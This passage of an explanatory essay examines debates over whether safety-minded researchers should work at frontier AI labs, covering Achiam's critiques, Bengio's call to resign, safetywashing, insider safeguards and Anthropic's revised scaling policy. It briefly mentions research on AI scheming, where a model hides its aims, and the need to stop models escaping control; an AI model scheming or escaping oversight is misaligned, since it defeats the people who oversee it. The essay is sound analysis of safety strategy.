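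The field moved towards Achiam on one practical point. At the end of 2022 he complained that almost no one in alignment wanted to write a specification of how an AI should behave, but a year later he was pleased that people had begun to. OpenAI has since published detailed specifications for its models. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, found the second version extremely helpful, though he criticised its long-term implications and strongly disagreed with several assumptions in the company's wider statement on safety.

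### Yudkowsky and the effective altruists

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for an international ban on large AI training runs, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary. Achiam wrote that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". He also denied that Yudkowsky had founded the alignment field and said that almost all of Yudkowsky's specific technical predictions had been wrong.

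Richard Ngo, then also at OpenAI, told Achiam that he misunderstood how policy works. Ngo argued that anyone who wants the police to arrest lawbreakers supports violence in the same sense as Yudkowsky, and that by describing the proposal as a call for violence, Achiam was spreading the idea he wanted to suppress. Mowshowitz sided with Ngo. They are right that Yudkowsky was proposing action by governments, not by individuals. But Mowshowitz's comparison with ordinary law enforcement is too mild, since Yudkowsky later explained that he meant strikes even on a nuclear-armed country that had not signed the treaty. Yudkowsky's intentions also don't settle whether Achiam was right to fear how an unstable reader might react.

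Mowshowitz checked the claim about predictions by asking two AI models to assess Yudkowsky's record, and both leaned towards "mostly true". This is weak evidence, because a reader who asked one of the models the same question about Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, got the same verdict.

Achiam also advised effective altruists not to seek power, because he thought their movement was too dysfunctional. Mowshowitz found some good points in this but thought the argument "proves far too much", because it would also rule out plenty of other institutions, probably including OpenAI after its board crisis.

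In July 2023, Achiam also complained that alignment researchers want AI to share human values but make little effort to understand the variety of values people hold. He wrote that many of them live very unusual lives and reject much of what most people care about, so it is unclear what they are trying to protect. Mowshowitz replied that Yudkowsky had been writing about the difficulty of defining human values for about sixteen years. Because nobody can yet state those values properly, Mowshowitz would rather keep humans alive and in control so that they can choose later. This answer is reasonable for someone who expects disaster by default, but less convincing for someone like Achiam, who expects humanity to survive and so cares more about whose values will shape the result.

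Some outsiders took the criticism well. Krueger (2022), an AI professor worried about extinction, wrote that one of Achiam's threads made "a lot of good points that seem underappreciated", but he also listed several significant disagreements.

### Have Achiam's views changed?

Achiam once shared many of the attitudes he later criticised. Achiam (2023) recalled that in 2019 he firmly opposed any sale of AI and distrusted anyone who supported it, including Altman and Greg Brockman. He wanted researchers to remove most of the risk from AGI before anyone used it for almost anything. In 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that a planned release was a terrible idea, and Altman then asked for his advice. By 2023 he thought releasing the models had taught the world a great deal about safety. He defined safety as "a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk", which requires the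 public to know what it is negotiating about.

He also now expects AGI sooner. In November 2022 he expected it within two decades and called other people's timelines and probabilities "way, way out of connection to reality". In February 2026 he told an audience that current systems might not differ much from AGI, and that within a couple of years people would look back and say they had crossed the threshold, according to a transcript from OpenAI (2026). *Did We Already Reach AGI?* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) discussed whether society had already crossed it. At least some of the people whose timelines he dismissed were closer to the truth than he was.

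He does not seem to have published a new estimate of the chance of extinction. If AGI is nearly here, the old estimate has to depend on AI systems not trying to kill everyone, or not managing to do so by 2032, rather than on AGI being far away.

In February 2026 he was still stressing mainly the dangers of people using AI against each other. He compared rival countries to chess programs, where one that looks ten moves ahead nearly always beats one that looks five. A country with far more computing power might plan better and frighten its rivals, so he wanted research on calming such crises, like the work on nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s. He also favoured stronger social safety nets. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, which suggests that he has become more worried about speed without adopting Yudkowsky's account of what will go wrong.

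### What other insiders say

Other people with experience of the labs agree with parts of Achiam's criticism. But some of the most common complaints come mainly from academics and other outsiders, and lab staff sometimes defend the community against them.

The complaint about overconfident forecasts mostly concerns Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, contrasts MIRI leaders' estimates of the probability of doom, above 90%, with much lower ones from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Both have studied the arguments for pessimism for years. The post concludes that if such people disagree this much, the field probably does not know what it is talking about yet.

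Events have given more support to the community's forecasts about capabilities than to its estimates of doom. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) that he expected AI to reach "AGI level" within two to four years. Cawley reported in *No one is prepared for the consequences* (2026) that by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying that AI development needed to slow down. But nothing that has happened yet can show whose estimate of doom is right, because someone who gives a 90% chance of extinction from superintelligence and someone who gives 1% would both have expected to be alive in 2026.

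Another criticism is that the community relies on theory and knows too little about working systems. McLean's interviewees included Ngo, and the mistakes they mentioned most often included relying too much on theoretical argument and holding weird or extreme views that put people off. The criticism about theory fits the field's early years better than its present. The same interviewees were most excited about governance research, testing how models behave and examining their internal workings, and the last two require real models. Outsiders also can't get much closer to the most advanced systems unless the labs let them.

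The complaint that safety researchers neglect peer review comes mainly from academics. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Transformer reports that specialists in language processing are frustrated with newcomers from AI safety who reinvent existing methods. But Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, explained that someone who expects AGI within two years thinks, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world".

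Peer review in computer science works poorly, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. But work that is published quickly still needs criticism from people who don't already agree with it. One group of researchers has compared work on scheming, in which an AI hides its aims, to the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, whose researchers saw what they hoped to see. The group making this comparison wants better evidence because it takes the risk of scheming seriously.

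Outside researchers may accept alarming results too easily, but lab staff are badly placed to criticise them for it, because their employers have a bias of their own. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A lab's reviewers may accept reassuring results too easily, so it would probably be useful for each group to review the other's work.

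The last common complaint is that the community treats anyone who builds AI as an enemy. Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, says that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for doing so. Other effective altruists disputed whether the accuser was prominent. Achiam has argued since 2022 that there is no clear line between alignment work and capabilities work, which would make such hostility hard to justify. Mowshowitz thinks the line is usually clear, even though much alignment work also improves capabilities.

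Some outsiders have also asked for more civility. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the researcher Andrew Critch called for more empathy and less vilification of OpenAI, though he also wanted to ban Microsoft from developing AGI. He shows that someone can oppose what a company does without despising its staff. The best defence of suspicion is OpenAI's record, including the computing power it promised and the exit agreements it hid. That record justifies distrusting the company's promises much better than it justifies insulting a researcher who joined to make models safer.

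### Knowledge, selection or self-interest?

Achiam says that working inside OpenAI taught him that gradual release was safer than secrecy, because he watched people use its models and saw what went wrong. But his defence of Altman shows that an insider's knowledge can be limited to what he has seen or heard himself. In November 2023 he felt confident that Altman had always been candid with him, and thought the board had acted on longstanding "philosophical, personal, and political issues". He acknowledged that he had not heard Altman's conversations with others. Murati and Ilya Sutskever had heard some of them, and later testified to a pattern of deception.

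Selection could produce a gap in views between insiders and outsiders even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind. Suppose 100 safety researchers join a lab, half of them alarmed about extinction and half fairly relaxed. Each year 20% of the alarmed ones leave in frustration, and 5% of the relaxed ones leave for other reasons. After four years about 20 alarmed and 41 relaxed researchers remain, so the share of safety staff who think the outside community exaggerates has risen from half to two-thirds. Employers can strengthen the effect by hiring and promoting people they find agreeable.

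Self-interest is harder to rule out. Achiam disclosed in 2023 that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success and invited readers to take his thoughts "with a grain of salt". Money cannot explain everything he said, since he opposed selling AI while working there and criticised the company in 2025 when he thought doing so might end his career. It also doesn't easily explain why Pachocki would call for a slowdown, although a leading lab might welcome one that also bound its rivals. People outside the labs have interests too, because their grants and reputations may depend on the danger being large.

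Departures offer a partial test of these explanations. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several senior safety and ethics staff left OpenAI that summer, including Achiam, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If their opinions of the wider community soften once they have sold their shares and found other work, self-interest or loyalty probably played a part. If their opinions stay the same, that would count against self-interest but would not show whether knowledge or selection explains them.

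To separate those two explanations, researchers would have to ask people the same questions before, during and after their time at a lab, and also question people who turned down similar jobs. It would also help to compare colleagues with different access to the most advanced models, since they may hold similar shares and have passed the same interviews. If only those with close access came to think that outsiders exaggerate, they probably learned it from the models.

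## Should people who care about safety work in the labs at all?

Some members of the wider safety community think people who take AI risk seriously should not work at frontier labs, even on safety. The most prominent call to leave came in October 2026 from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the right-to-warn letter two years earlier. Others advise deciding case by case. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* that "it's complicated", because the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. It first published this advice in June 2023 and revised it in May 2024, after events made it more concerned about such jobs.

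### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addresses researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the labs' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that a careful company must reach self-improving AI before a careless one, or the United States before China, because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build it safely.

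By late 2026 few people in the field would have disputed that the race was going too fast. Bengio remarks that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had just given speeches very similar to his at the UN Security Council. But safety staff can do good without slowing the race, for example by stopping a model from escaping and causing harm.

Bengio's advice to resign also depends on whether people would achieve more elsewhere. The alternative he offers is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and his letter is partly a recruitment notice. He therefore has an interest in persuading people to leave, though his advice is also more useful to them if they have another job to go to. It is weakest for people whose work requires a lab's unreleased models, which LawZero presumably cannot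 provide.

### Does safety work speed up AI development?

Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, makes a broader case against these jobs. He doubts that safety researchers can catch up with colleagues who keep making the models larger and connecting them to more of the world. He also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas. If he is right, safety researchers at these labs speed up the AI development they fear and do little to make it safer.

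The best evidence for the first half of this argument is the history of ChatGPT. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how alignment work there led to it. Paul Christiano, Amodei and other alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. Another project, WebGPT, taught a model to browse the internet. John Schulman presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined him, including Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, who later signed the right-to-warn letter. According to the essay, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into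 AI.

Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a similar effect. Against this, the essay cites an OpenAI result in which the company's raters preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had learned only from examples. Christiano also thought that holding back could make later progress more abrupt, since people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to exploit it. The essay objects that safety researchers have used this reasoning to justify speeding up progress on almost every ingredient of AI, each time assuming that some other ingredient would remain scarce.

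The history shows fairly clearly that alignment research made AI easier to sell, but not that the research did more harm than good. The essay explicitly leaves open whether faster progress has been bad for the world. The history is also an imperfect guide to jobs in 2026. OpenAI was a small research company when Christiano worked there, and the labs now employ thousands of people to improve and sell their products, so one more safety researcher probably speeds them up less. The kind of work matters too, because customers benefit greatly from teaching a model to follow instructions and less from checking whether it lies to its developers.

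80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed, and that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some of its readers. Its article at the time suggested that moving faster might help by keeping less cautious companies out of the field. Ellen pointed out that staff at three competing labs could all make this argument. At most one of those labs can be the most cautious, so most people who rely on the argument must be wrong about their own employer.

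### Safetywashing

Ellen also accuses the labs of safetywashing, which means presenting work or a company as doing more for safety than it does. A visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. On this argument, a safety researcher can do harm even if her work is excellent, because outsiders take her presence as evidence that the company is careful.

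Ellen thought 80,000 Hours was contributing to the problem. Its job board listed posts such as prompt engineer and IT support at the labs, and told readers it had picked its jobs by hand to help them tackle "the world's most pressing problems". When he complained, it removed one of the jobs he had flagged and kept most of the rest. He wanted a warning beside each listing, since many applicants would never read the long article about the drawbacks. 80,000 Hours could have met this modest request without changing its mind about the jobs.

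OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team all the computing power it had promised, which is probably the clearest example of a lab gaining credibility it had not earned. But outsiders know about the shortfall largely because people familiar with the team's work talked to a reporter and Jan Leike complained publicly when he resigned. Safety staff can withdraw the credibility they lend a lab if they are free to speak, which is one reason OpenAI's exit agreements did so much damage.

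The accusation of safetywashing fits companies' publicity better than it fits the safety work itself. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. One of Ellen's readers argued that safetywashing would continue without sincere safety staff, only a little less effectively. That is likely, but someone who thinks the public is too easily reassured would count even that small reduction as a gain.

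### Salary, equity and friendship

A third worry is that working at a lab changes people's judgement. Ellen thinks that working long hours for a profit-making company, among colleagues paid in the same way, clouds a researcher's judgement about safety. Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic to someone who already had doubts. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left in about August 2026.

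In Zarkesh's account, money matters less than the wish to be doing good. Anthropic justifies building the most advanced models partly by arguing that other companies would be worse. This gives its staff a reason to think badly of those companies, since anyone who came to trust OpenAI more would have to wonder whether their own work was making the race worse. Zarkesh saw how much motivated reasoning this produced only after leaving and talking to hundreds of people outside. People who give up a job have a motive to find fault with it, but Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, and believes that its founders were sincere. These concessions make the letter more persuasive than a purely hostile one.

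People outside the labs can deceive themselves in the same way. Bengio admits that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was a university professor and did not depend on a lab for his salary. Leaving a lab removes only some of the pressures on a person's judgement.

Some recruits take precautions against the financial incentives of working at a lab. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains why he was leaving a major funder of AI safety, after nearly seven years of research there, to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave the company or see its shares lose value, and he accepted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all,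 since his job might require him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

Pay and friendship could both sway anyone who evaluates models. Few employees will refuse a large part of their pay, but they could sell their shares as soon as the rules allow and buy assets whose value does not depend on AI. Anthropic's stock market listing should make that easier. There is no similar remedy for friendship. An employee who thinks a launch is reckless may find it harder to say so to people she likes than to give up the money.

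### The cost of staying on good terms

*What just happened?* also criticises the safety movement's overall strategy. For years its members avoided publicly criticising powerful people and gave them the benefit of the doubt, especially Altman and, to a lesser extent, Amodei. According to the essay, this kept the community from openly establishing who was fooling themselves and who was lying. The writer found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, only an endorsement of its safety team, and argues that his reputation for careful thought then counted in favour of OpenAI's strategy. The writer had also avoided such criticism, and was horrified to rediscover having strongly downvoted a post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, apparently for fear that the community would alienate OpenAI.

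The essay accepts that hardly anyone in any industry criticises an employer in public, but it holds Christiano to a higher standard because he was a leader of a movement that hoped to influence the world. Good relations with labs also brought benefits, since evaluators such as METR need access that labs can refuse. If the community had attacked OpenAI in 2019, the company might have become more careful, or it might just have hired people from elsewhere.

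Taken alone, this argument supports more criticism from outside but does not require anyone to resign, since a funder or an independent researcher can condemn a lab while a friend works there. In practice, outside criticism is hard to separate from the question of who works at the labs, because outsiders hope to be hired by them, depend on them for access, or are married to their staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose criticism did the most to expose OpenAI's exit agreements, had left the company and had been prepared to lose most of his family's wealth.

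### If she refuses, who takes the job?

The usual reply to all these objections is that the labs will build very powerful AI anyway, and would build it worse without safety-minded staff. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that many safety researchers feel trapped because they believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

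One of Ellen's readers argued in more detail for staying, on the grounds that a replacement would be less skilled and less concerned about safety. The reader added that beliefs spread within an organisation, so a company where some people argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. The reader even recommended capabilities jobs, because capability researchers may see developments that the safety team does not, and because managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of someone whose job is to worry about safety.

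Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, made a related argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He rejects the popular idea that every lab would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, and some competitors are racing because they want to, one careful company's withdrawal would not persuade them to stop. Lab leaders' later calls for a slowdown count somewhat against him, though calling for everyone to slow down requires no sacrifice until someone acts on it.

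Ellen answered the point about replacements by arguing that people's choices are not separate. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at the labs, he argued, a whole community would learn that the work was harmful and might start to restrict it. He would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people take the jobs, because then nobody would mistake the labs for a good cause.

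An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a careful researcher would prevent 4 units of harm but cause 6 by helping the lab move faster, for a net harm of 2. The person who would otherwise get the job would prevent 2 and cause 5, for a net harm of 3. She therefore reduces net harm by 1 unit if she takes the job. But if enough people refused the job for it to stay empty, net harm would be 2 units lower than with her in it.

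A boycott's effect depends on whether it could leave jobs empty. Labs pay enough that they could probably still fill most engineering jobs. They might be unable to fill a few senior alignment jobs that hardly anyone is qualified for, but those are also the jobs where a careful person could do the most good. If safety work prevents more harm than it causes, a successful boycott would be a mistake.

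### Ten people on the inside

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks it is worth having safety-minded employees at a lab even when they are a hopeless-looking minority. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical company in a great hurry that talks vaguely about the risks of AI and does not take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do. They have little political capital, and can only make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safety measures must therefore take few resources and hardly inconvenience anyone else.

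Shlegeris sees three uses for a group of ten people inside an AI company who are worried about safety. They can gather concrete evidence of danger, which might make the company care more. They can also put safeguards in place and try to make the company's models more trustworthy. He expects many more worried people to be outside the company than inside it, so he wants those outsiders to prepare research that the ten can use. He thinks "ten is much better than zero" and that every major developer should have at least a few such people.

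By this argument, the first ten safety advocates at a careless lab would matter far more than another ten at a lab that already has many, so someone who wants to install safeguards may do the most good at the company they trust least. A commenter on the post, who has advised many people on leaving AI companies, said that for this reason the argument did not apply to Anthropic. Anthropic might still be a good place for research that other companies could adopt.

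Several commenters thought Shlegeris was too hopeful about what ten people could do. One with experience at Google thought almost anything useful would disturb other people's work, because even finding out what other teams are doing means interrupting them. Ten safety researchers chosen at random would probably achieve little. A defender of the argument conceded that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. Other commenters feared that the company would keep its teams apart, stop its staff from publishing alarming results, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are troublemakers and stop hiring them.

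They also disagreed about resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The sceptic with experience at Google suggested 0.3%, since ten people would be about 1% of the researchers and the company would value their work less than their colleagues'. He thought they could still do useful work with that. The lower figure looks more realistic, since it would be surprising if a company that didn't care about safety gave it half the 6% share that Anthropic reported. One suggestion was to choose safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching its failures. A reluctant company would be most likely to adopt these, but they are also the ones Ellen would expect to help it sell more AI.

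The commenters then asked whether the repeated resignations at OpenAI showed that people who had tried to work from within had learned that it was futile. The participant who had advised people on leaving said that most of them had found their jobs very unpleasant and expected their research to go better elsewhere, and had not criticised their employer directly. Another counted about six who did condemn OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Someone who had left OpenAI said that distrust of its leaders had been a significant reason for going, but that bad safety policies had not, because it was so hard to know which policies were right.

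These reasons for leaving support different conclusions. If someone leaves because the job is miserable, that shows only that staying is hard, and a person who copes better might still do some good there. A departure after a failed attempt to introduce safeguards is evidence against Shlegeris's view. Departing employees' public statements rarely make clear which of these happened.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

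The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in general terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that keeps them from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. A loyal member may still complain more than anyone else, because she hopes that things will improve.

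Managers have more reason to listen to safety researchers who might leave if ignored, provided the managers want to keep them and believe that listening would make them stay. Suppose that postponing a launch would cost a lab $10 million and losing a group of researchers would cost it $30 million. The lab should postpone if ignoring the group would raise the chance of their leaving by more than about 33 percentage points. If the researchers would never leave, or have already decided to, the threat of losing them gives the lab no reason to postpone, because postponing won't change whether they stay.

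OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to quit can be when they threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The company could not survive without them, and it could easily avert their departure. The safety staff who left in 2024 had none of these advantages. They left one at a time, often for different reasons, and some of their colleagues had come to see them as an obstacle. Managers may not have wanted to keep them.

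Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. When demanding parents move their children from a failing state school to a private one, the school loses the people who would have fought to improve it. If a lab loses its safety advocates in the same way, managers who consult the more relaxed colleagues left behind will hear less disagreement and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

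Hirschman was also sceptical about dissenters who stay too long. Some American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues regularly let them state their doubts, felt that they had heard both sides, and carried on with the war. The officials were easy to discount because everyone knew what they would say and that they would not resign. A safety researcher whom the launch team invites to every meeting but never listens to is in much the same position, and Joshua Achiam's defence of access does not take this into account.

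Deciding whether to leave a lab is harder when its products are dangerous, because a researcher who quits is still exposed to whatever it builds, unlike a customer who stops going to a bad restaurant. Hirschman saw that this gives people a good reason to stay in an organisation that could do great harm, since someone sensible should be inside when the crisis comes. It also gives them an endless excuse, because the worse the organisation gets, the more important it seems to stay. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her resign and telling a friend outside the company.

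Leaving a lab does not always weaken the race, either, because those who leave may start a competitor. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post, presents as new the idea that they should found a safer lab, under a non-profit board with the power to fire the chief executive. The joke is that OpenAI had such a board and that Anthropic's founders had already left to start a safer lab. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR, an outside evaluator, did not add another competitor. He doubts that governments will restrain the labs while nobody outside can see what they are doing, and at METR he can try to give outsiders that view.

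### Staying and speaking in public

A compromise is to keep the job and say openly that the race should stop. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) argue that many people who joined labs to make AI safer privately think the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI. Ishual and Bagiński want them to say so publicly, and to explain that a saner world would agree not to build dangerous superintelligence until it knew how to do so safely. This would not require revealing anything confidential, so it would not cross the red line that Achiam described.

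Lab employees disagreed in the comments. One who works on capabilities at Anthropic supported a worldwide moratorium and regularly said so inside the company, and reported no particularly serious consequences for doing so. They thought working at Anthropic was probably good on balance, but would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way. Another commenter opposed a ban but thought it important that employees of OpenAI and other labs feel free to speak about the issue.

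Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the right-to-warn letter under his own name, gave the fullest objection to publicly calling for a ban. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, and he expected a public call for one to go unnoticed or to annoy people at the lab and reduce his influence. He compared dealing with a company's press office to "a repeated game", in which someone who causes trouble once loses permission to speak again. He also worried that senior managers would see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers. He preferred to use an internal memo to change a lab's culture, and he advised the public to assume that anyone who represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

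Nate Soares of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute replied that the public does not make this allowance. He said policymakers look to the labs for signs of danger, and if researchers go on podcasts only to discuss their hopes for alignment, listeners conclude that the scientists have things under control. Soares thought a dozen respected people in one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when roughly indifferent about leaving. Many employees may overestimate how much speaking out would hurt them.

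In the discussion under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own company, to be shut down. In July 2026 more than 860 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*. That letter made a much weaker demand, so it does not prove him wrong, but it does suggest that voicing worry openly had become far more acceptable in under a year. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, has since gone further under his own name and kept his job.

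Nanda's caution makes most sense for someone who has access to a few senior decision-makers and would lose it. Most safety researchers have no such access to protect, and few journalists want to quote them. Soares suggested that they mention in passing, whenever they speak about their research, that they think the world should stop. If the company objects, they can explain why this differs from sharing an unrelated political opinion and ask it to reconsider. If it still forbids the remark, Soares thinks they would probably do more good elsewhere.

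## How has the disagreement played out at Anthropic and other labs?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so their employees seldom have to convince them that AI could be catastrophic. People inside Anthropic disagree about whether a careful company helps by building the most capable models, and by building them fast. This disagreement became public in 2026 through a change to the company's safety framework, three resignations and some unusually frank statements by employees who stayed. Much less is publicly known about internal disputes at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

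### The case for a careful company at the frontier

The founding argument assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI. If so, the world is better off when the builders understand the danger and are willing to make sacrifices to avoid it, which is roughly how Zarkesh describes the premise. Such a company has to stay near the frontier because it can't study dangerous abilities in models it doesn't have, and because competitors and governments pay more attention to a company whose products succeed.

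Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Eleven other companies have now done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic did influence these companies, though copying a document is much easier for a company than delaying a model.

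The main objection is that a company that believes it must win will speed up whenever a competitor does, which gives the competitor a reason to speed up too. Suppose two labs each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they finish first and 30% if their rival does, and that hurrying adds 6 percentage points, whether one lab does it or both. If neither hurries, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 20%. A lab that hurries alone is sure to win, which by its own estimate cuts the risk to 16%. Its rival reasons the same way, and once both are hurrying, their chances are even again and the risk is 26%. Neither will then slow down alone, because it would expect the rival to win and the risk to rise to 36%.

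Both labs in this example are sincere, and by their own estimates they have made things worse. Whether they race depends largely on how dangerous each thinks the other's victory would be. If they put that danger at 12%, neither would start the race, since hurrying alone would raise the danger from 11% to 16%. But either would still join a race that the other had begun, because joining would put the danger at 17%, slightly below the 18% from staying out.

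Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's strategy has drifted in the direction the objection predicts. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to think it should push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the account of the early years must be partly second-hand. The account also leaves open whether Anthropic changed its mind because of competition or because it learned something about the risks.

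### The end of the pause commitment

The original framework set capability levels and named the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic committed to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not get the safeguards ready in time. On 24 February 2026 the company published version 3.0, which drops that commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models did so well on quick tests that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no single company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND concluded that nobody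 could currently protect a model against theft by the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The founding argument connects these reasons. Anthropic wrote that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that an executive put it more bluntly to Time magazine, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". As a further reason, Williams and Freund mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

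Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It kept its protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and promised to try hard to match any competitor whose measures were better and cost about the same. But it turned some future requirements, including stronger security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It replaced these with public reports on the overall risk from its models, every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

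It is debatable whether Anthropic broke a promise. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the commitment was never as firm as it looked, but Williams and Freund note that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises.

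Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release anyway will not have the same effect. They also thought that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, did not think sufficient regulation was likely.

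Honesty is a good defence of the announcement, but it does not support the original argument for founding Anthropic, which relied on the company being willing to make sacrifices that its competitors would not. The promise to stop was the clearest public sign of that willingness. A company that will stop only if others do can still be more careful than they are, but the limit of its caution then depends partly on its least careful competitor.

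The change also means that a worried employee can no longer point to a published threshold and ask why the company has not stopped, only to a goal that Anthropic has said is not a hard commitment. But staff with ordinary clearance can read the risk reports without redactions and can report possible breaches anonymously. If Anthropic justifies a release partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These terms are still changing. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

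### Mrinank Sharma's warning

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February, two weeks before the new policy came out. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. In his resignation letter, published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he hoped to take up poetry.

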